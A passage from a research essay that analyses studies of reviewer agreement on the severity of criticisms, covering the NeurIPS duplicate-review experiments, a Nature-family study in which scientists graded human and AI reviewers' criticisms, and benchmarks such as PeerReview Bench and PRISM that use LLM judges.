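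The full paper on the experiment, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, and the simulations in *Change the Funnel* suggest the same. A severity tier reserved for the worst few objections could be arbitrary for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a disproved theorem is probably easier to recognize than an outstanding paper.

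### How subjective the scores were, and what they predicted

Seven years after the 2014 conference, its organizers reanalyzed their data and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected the individual reviewer's opinion rather than a quality of the paper that other reviewers would also see.

Estimates based on one committee's scores may be too optimistic. Reviewers see one another's opinions before they give final scores, and a statistical model may not separate the resulting agreement from agreement about the paper's quality. Liu and colleagues found that the variance of scores for the same paper was 1.07 within a committee but 1.33 when they pooled both committees. The mock NIH panels had shown the same pattern more strongly.

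The organizers also compared accepted papers' quality scores with their later citation counts and found no correlation. They then traced where rejected papers had eventually appeared and found that, for those papers, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

Range restriction may explain part of this contrast, since accepted papers are more alike than rejected ones. Citations also depend on fashion and publicity, not just quality. Even so, the result fits the 2021 counts, in which committees agreed far more often on which papers to reject than on which to highlight. The organizers recommended putting less weight on publication at a top conference when assessing a researcher, but they did not want to eliminate subjective judgement from reviewing.

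### Different problems or different weights

A split verdict does not reveal whether two committees found different problems or weighed the same problem differently.

One rule of the 2021 experiment gives a little direct evidence about severity. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a "fatal flaw". The organizers rejected four papers for such a flaw despite one committee's approval. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, but they jointly set conditions for acceptance and both papers eventually got in. So a potentially fatal flaw was at issue in only 6 of the 203 split cases. If most rejecting committees had found a flaw they could defend as fatal, the rule would have blocked many more papers. Most splits therefore probably involved lesser problems, or different views of how much the paper's strengths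 made up for them.

Afterwards, the organizers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and discussion, and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the split papers, but heard from both committees on only 18. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some chairs described genuine disputes about the value of a contribution or the severity of its limitations. Others described a significant problem that only one committee had found, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work. Each explanation therefore applies to some papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many.

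Liu and colleagues used a language model to divide 2,319 written reviews into separate claims, each about one problem or merit of a paper, and to match claims that made the same point. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, even counting matches at different levels of detail. Exact restatements made up 11.9%. In a paper's combined reviews, 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

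Some of the matches are complaints that fit many papers. Liu and colleagues sorted concrete criticisms into 100 kinds. Another reviewer of the same paper raised the same kind of criticism in 16.2% of cases, and a reviewer of an unrelated paper did so in 6.1%.

These figures suggest that the two committees mostly discussed different things. They don't establish that this caused the split verdicts, because most claims in a review are minor. Two committees could raise different minor complaints and still disagree about the severity of one large problem they both saw.

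The area chairs' notes are of some help, because chairs had to choose what to mention. A typical note contained four claims, while the reviewers had raised 18 issues. If chairs picked out the most serious problems, and serious problems were easier to notice, the claims in their notes should have appeared in the other committee's reviews more often than reviewers' claims in general. They appeared there 35.3% of the time, almost exactly the general rate. But chairs may not have been choosing by severity. They kept 5.7% of issues raised by one reviewer, 27.1% of those raised by two and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. They were as likely to keep a criticism that the paper contradicted as one that it supported.

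Some of the disagreement also comes from criticisms that are wrong. A language model checked criticisms against the papers and found that the text clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete ones. The share may have been lower at the time of review, since the check used the final versions, to which authors could have added material that reviewers had said was missing.

The 298 papers are the duplicated papers whose reviews are public. Only accepted papers are in that set, so it is not a random sample of the experiment. Their number equals the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, minus the four with fatal flaws, so the committees probably disagreed on about two thirds of them. Comparing the overlap in papers they disagreed on with the overlap in papers they both accepted would show more directly whether noticing different problems leads to different verdicts.

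Liu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which twenty participants each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers. For one set, they all received the same checklist of 100 questions about possible problems, which a language model had already answered for each paper. The reported variances imply that two participants would put a pair of papers in opposite orders 48% of the time without the checklist and 32% of the time with it. The shared checklist thus removed about a third of the disagreement, although some participants may simply have followed the model's answers. The rest could come from participants weighing the same problems differently, but they ranked whole papers and did not grade individual objections.

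## Forty-five scientists grade the criticisms of Nature-family papers

Kim and colleagues recruited scientists to grade objections that other reviewers had raised, which the grant panels and the NeurIPS committees did not do. For some papers, two scientists graded the same list. The study is among the most direct measurements of whether experts agree on how much an objection matters.

### The papers, the reviewers and the order of grading

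The study covers 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and five sister journals. The journals had published the reviews of each paper, and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so human and AI reviewers could comment on the same text. The researchers divided the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers per paper into single criticisms by hand, following the reviewers' bullet points and numbering.

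Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each wrote one more review of every paper. They could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web except for the publishers' sites. Their prompt limited them to five criticisms, each about a major issue, listed in order of importance. The human and AI reviews together yielded 2,960 criticisms.

The 45 scientists graded criticisms of papers in their own subfields, spending about three hours on each paper. They had no training session beforehand. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently graded every criticism, so 908 criticisms have two sets of grades.

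Each scientist judged whether a criticism was correct and how significant it was. The form's instructions were to answer "not correct" if the scientist had even slight doubt that the whole main point was correct and clearly stated. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had supplied enough evidence.

### The wording of the three levels

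| Level | Definition on the form |
|---|---|
| Significant | "insightful and helpful for improving the paper" |
| Marginally significant | "not directly helpful for improving the paper" but worth keeping in the review, such as typos, matters of style or advice to submit elsewhere |
| Not significant | "a very minor item that should not affect the acceptance of the paper", better removed from the review |

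This scale has no tier for fatal flaws. An error that destroys the paper's conclusion and a missing robustness check both count as significant, so the study can't show whether experts agree on which flaws should stop publication.

The definitions also measure how useful a comment is to the authors, which is not quite the same as how severe the problem is. An AI reviewer of one paper on psychiatric disorders objected that the authors had predicted brain abnormalities in patients from gene-expression data on healthy donors. The scientist called the criticism accurate but not constructive, because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. A flaw nobody can fix may rank low for helpfulness even though it may be the most severe kind.

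The two lower levels are hard to tell apart in principle. Neither a middle-level comment nor a typo should affect acceptance, so the levels differ only in whether the comment belongs in the review. Two scientists can agree that a typo is trivial and still disagree about whether reviewers should mention it. "Advice to submit elsewhere" is even harder to grade. In the study's illustration of the form, a human reviewer argues that a new infrared detector was too small an advance for *Nature Communications*. One scientist might read that as advice about journals and grade it marginal, while another might treat it as a serious objection to the paper's novelty.

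### Agreement on 908 criticisms

| | Criticisms | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| – by human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| – by AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significance, all | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| – by human reviewers | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| – by AI reviewers | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
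| Evidence, all | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| – by human reviewers | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| – by AI reviewers | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

The number of criticisms falls from one question to the next because a scientist who answered "not correct" or "not significant" skipped the remaining questions about that criticism. Kappa and AC1 are far apart for correctness and evidence, where nearly all the answers were favourable, which is why Kim and colleagues rely on AC1. The grades for significance were more evenly spread, and the two measures are closer. Significance has the lowest percent agreement and the lowest AC1, but not the lowest kappa.

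The two scientists agreed on every question for 448 of the 908 criticisms (49%). They disagreed about correctness on 129, about significance on 298 and about evidence on 33.

The appendix on agreement does not show which levels the scientists confused, but the published counts give part of the answer. Both scientists judged the evidence for 583 criticisms, so both had graded these above the bottom level. They had chosen the same level for 390 of them. For the other 193, one scientist had chosen significant and the other marginally significant.

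| Grades by the two scientists | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both significant | 299 |
| Both marginally significant | 91 |
| Both not significant | 55 |
| One significant, one marginally significant | 193 |
| One not significant, one higher | 105 |

The scientists agreed rather well at the lower boundary, where one would expect the most trouble from the wording. Counting only whether they thought a correct criticism was worth keeping in the review, they agreed on 86% of the 743, with a kappa of 0.43. When one of them chose "not significant", the other did so 51% of the time, although that level made up only 14% of the grades.

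The scientists agreed less about which criticisms were significant than about which were not worth making. The rounded AC1 of 0.44 implies that between 36 and 99 of the 105 criticisms in the last row received ratings two levels apart. If the scientists had been asked only whether each criticism was significant, they would therefore have agreed on 61% to 69% of them, with a kappa between about 0.18 and 0.38. So the use of three levels is not the main reason they agreed less on significance than on correctness.

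Agreement on significance was about the same for human and AI criticisms. Kappa was lower for the AI ones, probably because scientists put more of them in the top level. Agreement on correctness differed more. Both scientists judged 11 of the human reviewers' criticisms incorrect, and only one of the two rejected another 87. For AI reviewers, the figures were 25 and 42. When one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed 54% of the time if an AI had written it and 20% if a human had.

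The AI reviewers' mistakes may be easier to verify. One criticism from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the scientist pointed to the lines containing the correction. Human comments were often short and informal, so scientists had more room to disagree about them when following the form's instruction to reject anything unclear.

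All these figures come from 27 pairs of scientists, with each pair grading a different paper, and the study gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't separate differences in the scientists' leniency from scatter in their grades.

### More significant criticisms, and more wrong ones

The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, which gave the researchers two human reference points. They scored significance as 2, 1 or 0, counting only criticisms that a scientist had judged correct. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct and well supported and scored 2 for significance.

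| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Well supported | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The criticisms from all three AI reviewers were rated more significant on average than those from the top-rated human, but they were wrong more often, by 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2 still had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on that measure.

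Limiting the AI reviewers to five criticisms, all of them major, probably raised their averages, although Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar. A reviewer under this limit leaves out typos. Human reviewers had no limit and listed 8.8 criticisms on average, including small corrections that journals expect them to mention. In total, scientists assigned the top level to the top-rated humans' criticisms 570 times and to GPT-5.2's 260 times. Comparing the AI reviews with each human's five most important points would have been fairer.

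Some evidence suggests that the limit isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers later let GPT-5.4 list up to 15 criticisms per paper, it listed about seven, and the share that passed did not fall. But an LLM judge graded the criticisms in that test, and GPT-5.4's instructions presumably still favoured major issues.

Presentation may also have helped the AI reviewers. Each of their criticisms came with quotations and a paragraph arguing that the problem was serious. In an example from the study, an AI reviewer of a molecular-dynamics paper calls a missing safeguard in the code a material risk to reproducibility, while a human reviewer of the same paper simply asks for a comparison with another method. The uniform format of the AI reviews would have made them easy to recognize, so the scientists were not grading blind.

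### Inflated minor issues

The scientists could add comments, and the researchers sorted 260 remarks about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 kinds. The two most common kinds both concern severity. In 54 remarks, a scientist said the AI reviewer had treated normal practice in the field as a flaw. In another 46, a scientist said it had been too harsh or had asked for something unrealistic or beyond the paper's scope.

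Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for making global projections from models whose main predictors explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist who graded this criticism answered that 36% is impressive in ecology. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its fits. The scientist who graded that criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and that nobody expects authors to release it.

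Reviewers who inflate minor issues also raise more significant ones on average. These findings are consistent because the average depends on which problems a reviewer mentions, whereas inflation is the gap between how serious the reviewer makes a problem sound and how serious it is. Suppose a human reviewer lists three important problems and six typos, and describes the typos as typos. This reviewer has a low average significance but has exaggerated nothing. An AI reviewer that lists three important problems and two trivial ones, and presents all five as major, has a higher average but has exaggerated twice.

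The grades fit this account. The AI reviewers had instructions to report only major issues, but in 396 of the 1,166 cases (34%) where a scientist accepted an AI criticism as correct, the scientist graded it below the top level.

The scale also fails to capture some exaggeration. "Significant" is the highest grade on the form, so a fair statement of an important problem and an exaggerated one can receive the same grade. A scientist called one of GPT-5.2's objections to a study of bacterial communities "harsh, but correct". Other exaggerated criticisms received no significance grade because scientists had judged them incorrect. Kim and colleagues name an overly critical stance as one of three weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms.

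It is unclear how common inflation is, because commenting was optional for the scientists. Even if each of those 100 remarks concerned a different criticism, they would cover about 7% of the 1,377 gradings of AI criticisms. The researchers did not sort complaints about human reviewers in the same way, so the remarks are weak evidence that AI reviewers exaggerate more than people do.

### How often two reviewers raise the same criticism

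The researchers also compared every criticism of a paper with every criticism by its other reviewers, 65,704 pairs in all. They counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to do the matching, after its labels matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

When one criticism was taken from each of two reviewers, the two matched in about 3% of pairs if both reviewers were human, 21% if both were AI, and 5% if one was human and the other AI. These rates exaggerate the difference between humans and AI because they depend on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. If two people each make nine criticisms and share three, only 3 of 81 pairs match, or 4%, although each person has made a third of the criticisms on the other's list. If two AI reviewers each make four criticisms and share three, 3 of 16 pairs match, or 19%,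 and each has covered three quarters of the other's list. With lists of these lengths, which are roughly those in the study, a fivefold difference in the match rate corresponds to a little over a twofold difference in coverage.

The human figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%. The raw rate was 6% before the researchers corrected for the model's false matches. In the test, the model wrongly matched about 3% of pairs of different criticisms, which is a large error when the true rate is so low. The test also contained no pairs from two humans.

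Still, other work supports the finding that AI reviewers resemble one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 75,800 ICLR reviews, about a fifth of which a detector had classified as AI-generated, and concluded that AI reviewers' perspectives are less diverse than those of humans.

In the Nature-family study, one AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, hardly more than the 25.8% that another human covered. But the AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper for 64.2% of the human's criticisms, compared with 43.8% for a second human. AI reviewers thus often examined the same figure or method as a person but objected to something else about it.

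Coverage also rises with the number of points a reviewer makes. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model without such a tight limit raised a median of 36 concerns per review, against 11 for humans. It covered 52% of the human reviewers' pooled concerns about ICLR papers and 33% of those about *Nature Communications* papers. A human reviewer covered 27% and 14% of the other human reviewers' concerns, respectively.

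Some kinds of objection still seem to come mostly from humans. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system did, about matters such as scope, novelty and motivation. These concerns can decide whether a journal accepts a paper, but studies in which AI reviewers grade only their own objections will miss them.

Reviewers were somewhat more likely to raise the same problem when it was severe. A single AI reviewer covered 36.3% of the human criticisms that scientists had graded fully positive, compared with 26.9% of all human criticisms. Among correct AI criticisms, 63.5% of those that a human had also raised received the top grade for significance, compared with 57.6% of the rest. The difference is real but small, so one can infer little about how serious an objection is from the fact that only one reviewer raised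 it.

### Language models as graders

Expert grading took 469 hours, so Kim and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could replace the scientists. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the papers and the 908 criticisms, and asked them the same three questions.

| Agreement on significance | Percent | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 59.9% | 0.44 |
| LLM judges and the first scientist | 54.0–56.9% | 0.43–0.44 |
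| LLM judges and the second scientist | 61.6–64.5% | 0.52–0.55 |
| Two LLM judges | 85.3–89.3% | 0.83–0.88 |

By these numbers, the models agree with scientists about as well as scientists agree with one another. The paper compares these agreement rates with a baseline of 33.3%, the rate expected from choosing among three levels at random. Grading every criticism "significant" would be a tougher baseline. Among the 743 criticisms that both scientists accepted, between 56% and 60% of the scientists' grades were "significant", so this method would match a typical scientist about as often as the models did. The agreement rates therefore don't show that the models can tell important criticisms from minor ones.

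The models' strong agreement with one another has a similar weakness. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, percent agreement was 89.3% and AC1 was 0.88. On a three-level scale, these figures imply that the two judges put more than four fifths of their grades in a single level, so they could often match by chance. The paper reports no kappa for the LLM judges.

The LLM judges' instructions help explain the pattern, because they set a more detailed and more lenient standard than the one given to the scientists whose judgments the models were meant to reproduce. The prompt defined a criticism as significant if it would help the paper, and kept the middle level for trivial typos and pure matters of style. The models were also instructed to accept a criticism whose main point held even if a detail was wrong, whereas the scientists were instructed to reject a criticism if any part of its main point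 was doubtful.

Knowledge of the field explained some of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 and the scientists about significance. One AI reviewer objected that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100%. GPT-5.4 graded the objection significant because efficiency was a headline result, but both scientists graded it not significant because small excesses are a familiar measurement artefact. GPT-5.4 also underrated some objections. It graded a request to connect brain-imaging results with patients' symptoms as marginal because the core results would not change, but both scientists graded it significant.

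The models were poor at predicting where scientists would disagree. The researchers sorted the possible outcomes for two scientists into ten classes and asked the models to choose one for each criticism. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. A model that always chose the most common class, in which both scientists accept the criticism but disagree about its significance, would have been right 32.8% of the time.

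### PeerReview Bench

The researchers used the scientists' grades and an LLM judge to build PeerReview Bench, a test of AI reviewers on 78 of the papers. Four papers dropped out because their human reviews contained no fully positive criticism. For each remaining paper, the AI reviewer writes up to five criticisms, and the benchmark calculates two numbers. *Precision* is the share of those criticisms that the LLM judge grades fully positive. *Recall* is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

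F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |

The F1 scores measure how well a model writes reviews, so a score of 50.5% does not mean that the model and the scientists gave half the criticisms the same severity grade.

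Low recall accounts for most of the gap to 100%, which Kim and colleagues interpret as substantial room for improvement. But a paper has ten fully positive human criticisms on average, and an AI reviewer limited to five can seldom match them all. When GPT-5.4 was allowed up to 15 criticisms, its recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6%. The benchmark includes no F1 for a human reviewer, but it might also be low, since one human covers only about a quarter of another's criticisms.

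Precision depends on the LLM judge, which appears to be generous. Scientists graded 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the benchmark gives it a precision of 88.9%. The figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark ran a later version of the software around the models, so the criticisms may differ somewhat, but a software update seems unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The gap also varies between models, which is a bigger problem than the generosity itself because it can change how far apart the models appear. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3.0 Pro by about 10 points when scientists graded the criticisms and by 36 points when the LLM judge did.

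## An LLM judge and human researchers sort flaws into critical and minor

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) relies on an LLM judge even more heavily than PeerReview Bench does. In its benchmark, one model decides which flaws exist and how severe each one is. The paper then compares a sample of the model's grades with those of human researchers.

### From 600 papers to two tiers

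The benchmark uses 200 papers from each of three machine-learning conferences: ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. Five AI reviewers each reviewed every paper, and the conferences supplied the human reviews. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It handles each paper in stages:

1. It splits the human and AI reviews into single flaws and merges those that point to the same error.
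2. It checks each flaw against the paper and discards it if the problem isn't there, if the reviewer misunderstood something or if the request is unreasonable.
3. It labels each remaining flaw critical or minor.
4. It traces each flaw back to its position in the review.

The merging leaves some duplicates. For one ICML paper, the list had 52 entries for about 24 distinct flaws. The rule about unreasonable requests also mixes validity with severity. Scientists in the Nature-family study often complained that AI reviewers demanded too much, and this rule would exclude such demands as invalid instead of giving them a low severity grade.

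| Tier | Definition in the judge's prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Needs new experiments, revised proofs or changes to core claims | 2 |
| Minor | Needs only editing, such as clearer text, missing citations or fuller documentation | 1 |

In borderline cases, the judge should label a flaw critical if fixing it could plausibly change the main conclusions, and minor if the fix is purely editorial.

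These definitions tie severity to how much work the repair takes, which is more concrete than asking whether a flaw is "major". But the judge doesn't seem to apply them strictly. It accepted 20 flaws in the same ICML paper and labelled all of them minor. One was that the authors claimed their method learns features that hold across different kinds of data, but never measured this directly. Another was that a theoretical bound rested on an unjustified approximation. The first seems to need a new experiment and the second may need a revised proof, so both could be critical under the definitions.

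The definitions also produce some of the paper's findings. The prompt lists methods and experiments under critical flaws and clarity under minor ones. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues report that 93.1% of the critical flaws human reviewers raised concern methods or experiments, while clarity accounts for 1.5% of critical flaws and 27.2% of minor ones. They take this as a sign that reviewers adapt their focus to severity.

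They also report that all the false flaws, whether from human or AI reviewers, were minor. The prompt calls for a severity label only if a flaw is valid, so a false flaw was unlikely to be labeled critical.

### Why almost every review scores 0.97

The benchmark calculates a *prioritization score* to measure whether a review puts its critical flaws first. Each valid flaw contributes its weight, discounted by its position *p* among the valid flaws in the review:

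CPS = Σ w / log₂(p + 1)

The normalized score, nCPS, is this sum divided by its value for the best possible order. The first flaw counts in full, the second at 63%, the third at 50% and the fourth at 43%. The paper's example is a review with two critical and two minor flaws that alternate, starting with a minor one. The table adds other orders of the same four flaws.

| Order of the flaws | CPS | nCPS |
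|---|---|---|
| Critical, critical, minor, minor | 4.19 | 1.00 |
| Minor, critical, minor, critical | 3.62 | 0.86 |
| Minor, minor, critical, critical | 3.49 | 0.83 |
| Random order, on average | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The worst possible order still scores 0.83. With weights of 2 and 1, a review that contains any valid flaw can't score below about 0.81, however long it is. The human reviews averaged 0.975, and the five AI reviewers averaged between 0.967 and 0.984. An appendix to the paper describes ranking flaws as a solved problem for modern language models, but the main text more cautiously says that the score may not distinguish between reviewers.

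A review also scores 1 automatically if all its flaws are in the same tier. For the ICML paper with 20 minor flaws, any order scored 1. An AI reviewer can therefore score well by missing the critical flaws. Of the five AI reviewers, SEA-E found the smallest share of critical flaws, 19.7%, and had the highest prioritization score.

The judge assigns the labels, so the score measures only whether reviewers put the flaws it labels critical first. If the judge had assigned its labels at random, reviews with two flaws in each tier would still have averaged 0.92. Conversely, a reviewer who ordered flaws perfectly by an expert's grades would lose points wherever the judge's labels differed from the expert's. Recalculating the score with human severity labels would have helped separate these effects, but the paper reports no such test.

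Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 150 papers with a second judge, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. The prioritization scores hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the measure doesn't depend on the judge, but scores confined to such a narrow range would hardly change with any judge. The share of critical flaws that a reviewer found changed more. For Reviewer2, the AI reviewer that found the most, it was 61.3% with Gemini as the judge and 50.9% with MiMo. The paper doesn't report how often the two judges gave the same flaw the same label.

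### Fifteen researchers grade a sample

To check the judge, 15 senior researchers used the same criteria to grade flaws and arguments from 25 of the papers. The software had already extracted these, so the comparison is mostly about grading, not what people would have noticed themselves.

| Judgement | Kappa | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which aspect of the paper an argument concerns | 0.69 | 78.4% exact |
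| Which aspect of the paper a flaw concerns | 0.53 | 64.7% exact |
| Whether a flaw is critical or minor | 0.33 | 100% within one tier |
| Whether a flaw is valid | not given (F1 0.88) | 78.2% exact |

Agreement on severity was much weaker than agreement on topic. The 0.69 covers all arguments, including praise, so 0.53 is the fairer comparison. The gap is still notable because severity is defined largely by topic.

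Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues report high rates of agreement within one level, including 100% for severity, and infer that people and the judge differ only in borderline cases. The inference fails for severity because there are only two levels, minor and critical, in both the appendix describing the researchers' task and the judge's prompt. Agreement within one level would therefore be 100% even if the judge and the researchers had disagreed about every flaw.

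Because all disagreements are the same size, the weights have no effect, and the weighted kappa of 0.33 is an ordinary Cohen's kappa. The paper doesn't give the exact rate of agreement, but if the judge and the researchers called the same share of flaws critical, the formula narrows the range of possible rates.

| Share of flaws that each calls critical | Exact agreement | When one says critical, the other agrees |
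|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 40% |
| 20% | 79% | 46% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |

So the judge and the researchers probably gave opposite grades to between an eighth and a third of the flaws. Unless critical flaws were common, a flaw the judge graded critical had less than a 50% chance of getting the same grade from a researcher.

This doesn't show that the judge is worse than a person, because the paper doesn't report how well the researchers agree with one another. The Nature-family study used a different scale, but the kappa of roughly 0.18 to 0.38 estimated there for a two-way choice suggests that the judge's 0.33 may be close to what a second human would achieve.

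The agreement figures for validity give no evidence that people would discard the same flaws as the judge, although every later severity label depends on that step. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues cite the F1 of 0.88 as strong practical consistency, but this F1 counts only agreement that a flaw is real. With 78.2% exact agreement, it would be 2 × 0.782 / (2 × 0.782 + 0.218), or 0.88, even if the judge and the researchers had never agreed that a flaw was false.

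### Overall ratings by language models and people

Overall ratings reflect much besides severity, but far more data exist for them, and they show how language models use a scale. Comparisons with conference decisions need some care because chairs base those decisions partly on the human reviews. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that human reviewers caught a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points, and that no AI reviewer showed a significant difference. They conclude that only human reviews respond to a paper's merit. But the AI reviewer Reviewer2 showed a larger difference, 5.8 points, which was not significant because its scores varied more.

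Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, chose 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, matched by topic. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 as talks (orals). Three models each reviewed every paper once, using the conference's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
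|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human ratings separated posters from orals. No model gave a 0 or a 10, while the human ratings included both.

The reported test statistics and p-values fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers better than the stated 200 and 100. If the smaller numbers are right, a random accepted paper scored higher than a random rejected one 92% of the time in the human ratings and 69% to 79% of the time in the models' ratings, counting ties as half.

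The human ratings have two advantages here. Each averages several reviewers' scores, which removes some scatter and allows values such as 5.33, while each model gave one rating in steps of two. The human ratings also helped decide which papers became orals. A second human committee might not have chosen the same orals either, since the paired NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on very few of their top papers. The models' failure on orals is therefore weak evidence that they judge quality worse than people do, but it does show that their ratings cannot replace human ones in choosing orals.

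Ratings also cluster in a few grades when models grade individual problems. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that finds usability problems in software. When its developers asked a model to rate severity, it gave many problems the same rating on both three-level and five-level scales, so they had it rank the problems instead.

Gemini's higher ratings are an example of a leniency difference, which can be large. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from three conferences, all with ten-point scales. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.50 to 2.43 points higher than the human reviewers did, on average. GPT-5.4 was 0.45 points below them at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below at ICLR 2025. On the 2025 papers, the two models differed by 2.35 points on average, more than the one-point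 gap between a 5 and a 6, the ratings on either side of that conference's acceptance threshold.

Human raters with shared training can be much closer in harshness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that two trained people differed in average harshness by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while a panel of LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because the gap between the harshest and mildest raters tends to grow with the size of the panel.

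Subtracting a constant from a lenient model's ratings would not fully correct them. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini rate 1,441 papers. Its ratings averaged 6.86, against 5.70 for human reviewers. It rated ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than people did when the human average was 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when the human average was 7.5. The model rated nearly all papers between 5 and 8, so it overrated the weak ones. Subtracting the average difference of 1.16 points from every rating would leave the weak papers too high and push the strong ones further below their human scores.

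### Asking the same model again

An LLM judge may also disagree with itself. The most direct evidence on severity comes from a software design study, *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), in which GPT-4o looked for usability flaws in program code in separate sessions. Its answers about whether a flaw existed matched across sessions 82% to 85% of the time, but its severity ratings matched only 56% to 57% of the time. Weighted kappa for severity was near 0.6, so many changes in rating were probably small. The paper also reports a slightly negative Krippendorff's alpha, which is hard to reconcile with that kappa and suggests that the two were calculated on different data or in different ways.

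Overall paper ratings also shift between runs. *Review Arcade* (2026) had four open-weight models review the same papers three times with the same prompt. For 40.5% of the papers, the three scores were not all the same, and for 22.1% they were more than 0.5 apart. These differences mostly cancelled out over the whole set, so a benchmark average can look stable even when the scores of individual papers are not. The models' average error against human scores varied by only about 0.02 between runs, but by up to 0.25 between prompts.

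Instructions about strictness have a much larger effect. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the same ICLR papers under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Rated 3 or 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each paper with reference papers | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| No reference papers | 3% | 31% | 66% |
| Act as the most critical reviewer on the committee | 20% | 73% | 7% |

This shift is partly the model following instructions, because asking for a harsh reviewer changes more than the wording. Even so, the share of papers rated 8 depends heavily on the instructions. The wording of the review a judge reads can matter too. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 LLM-based measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites of 674 human reviews. The rewrites kept the meaning, but most measures still shifted systematically. The study did not test severity labels, but a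 judge that reacts to phrasing might also rate a flaw as more severe if it is worded forcefully.

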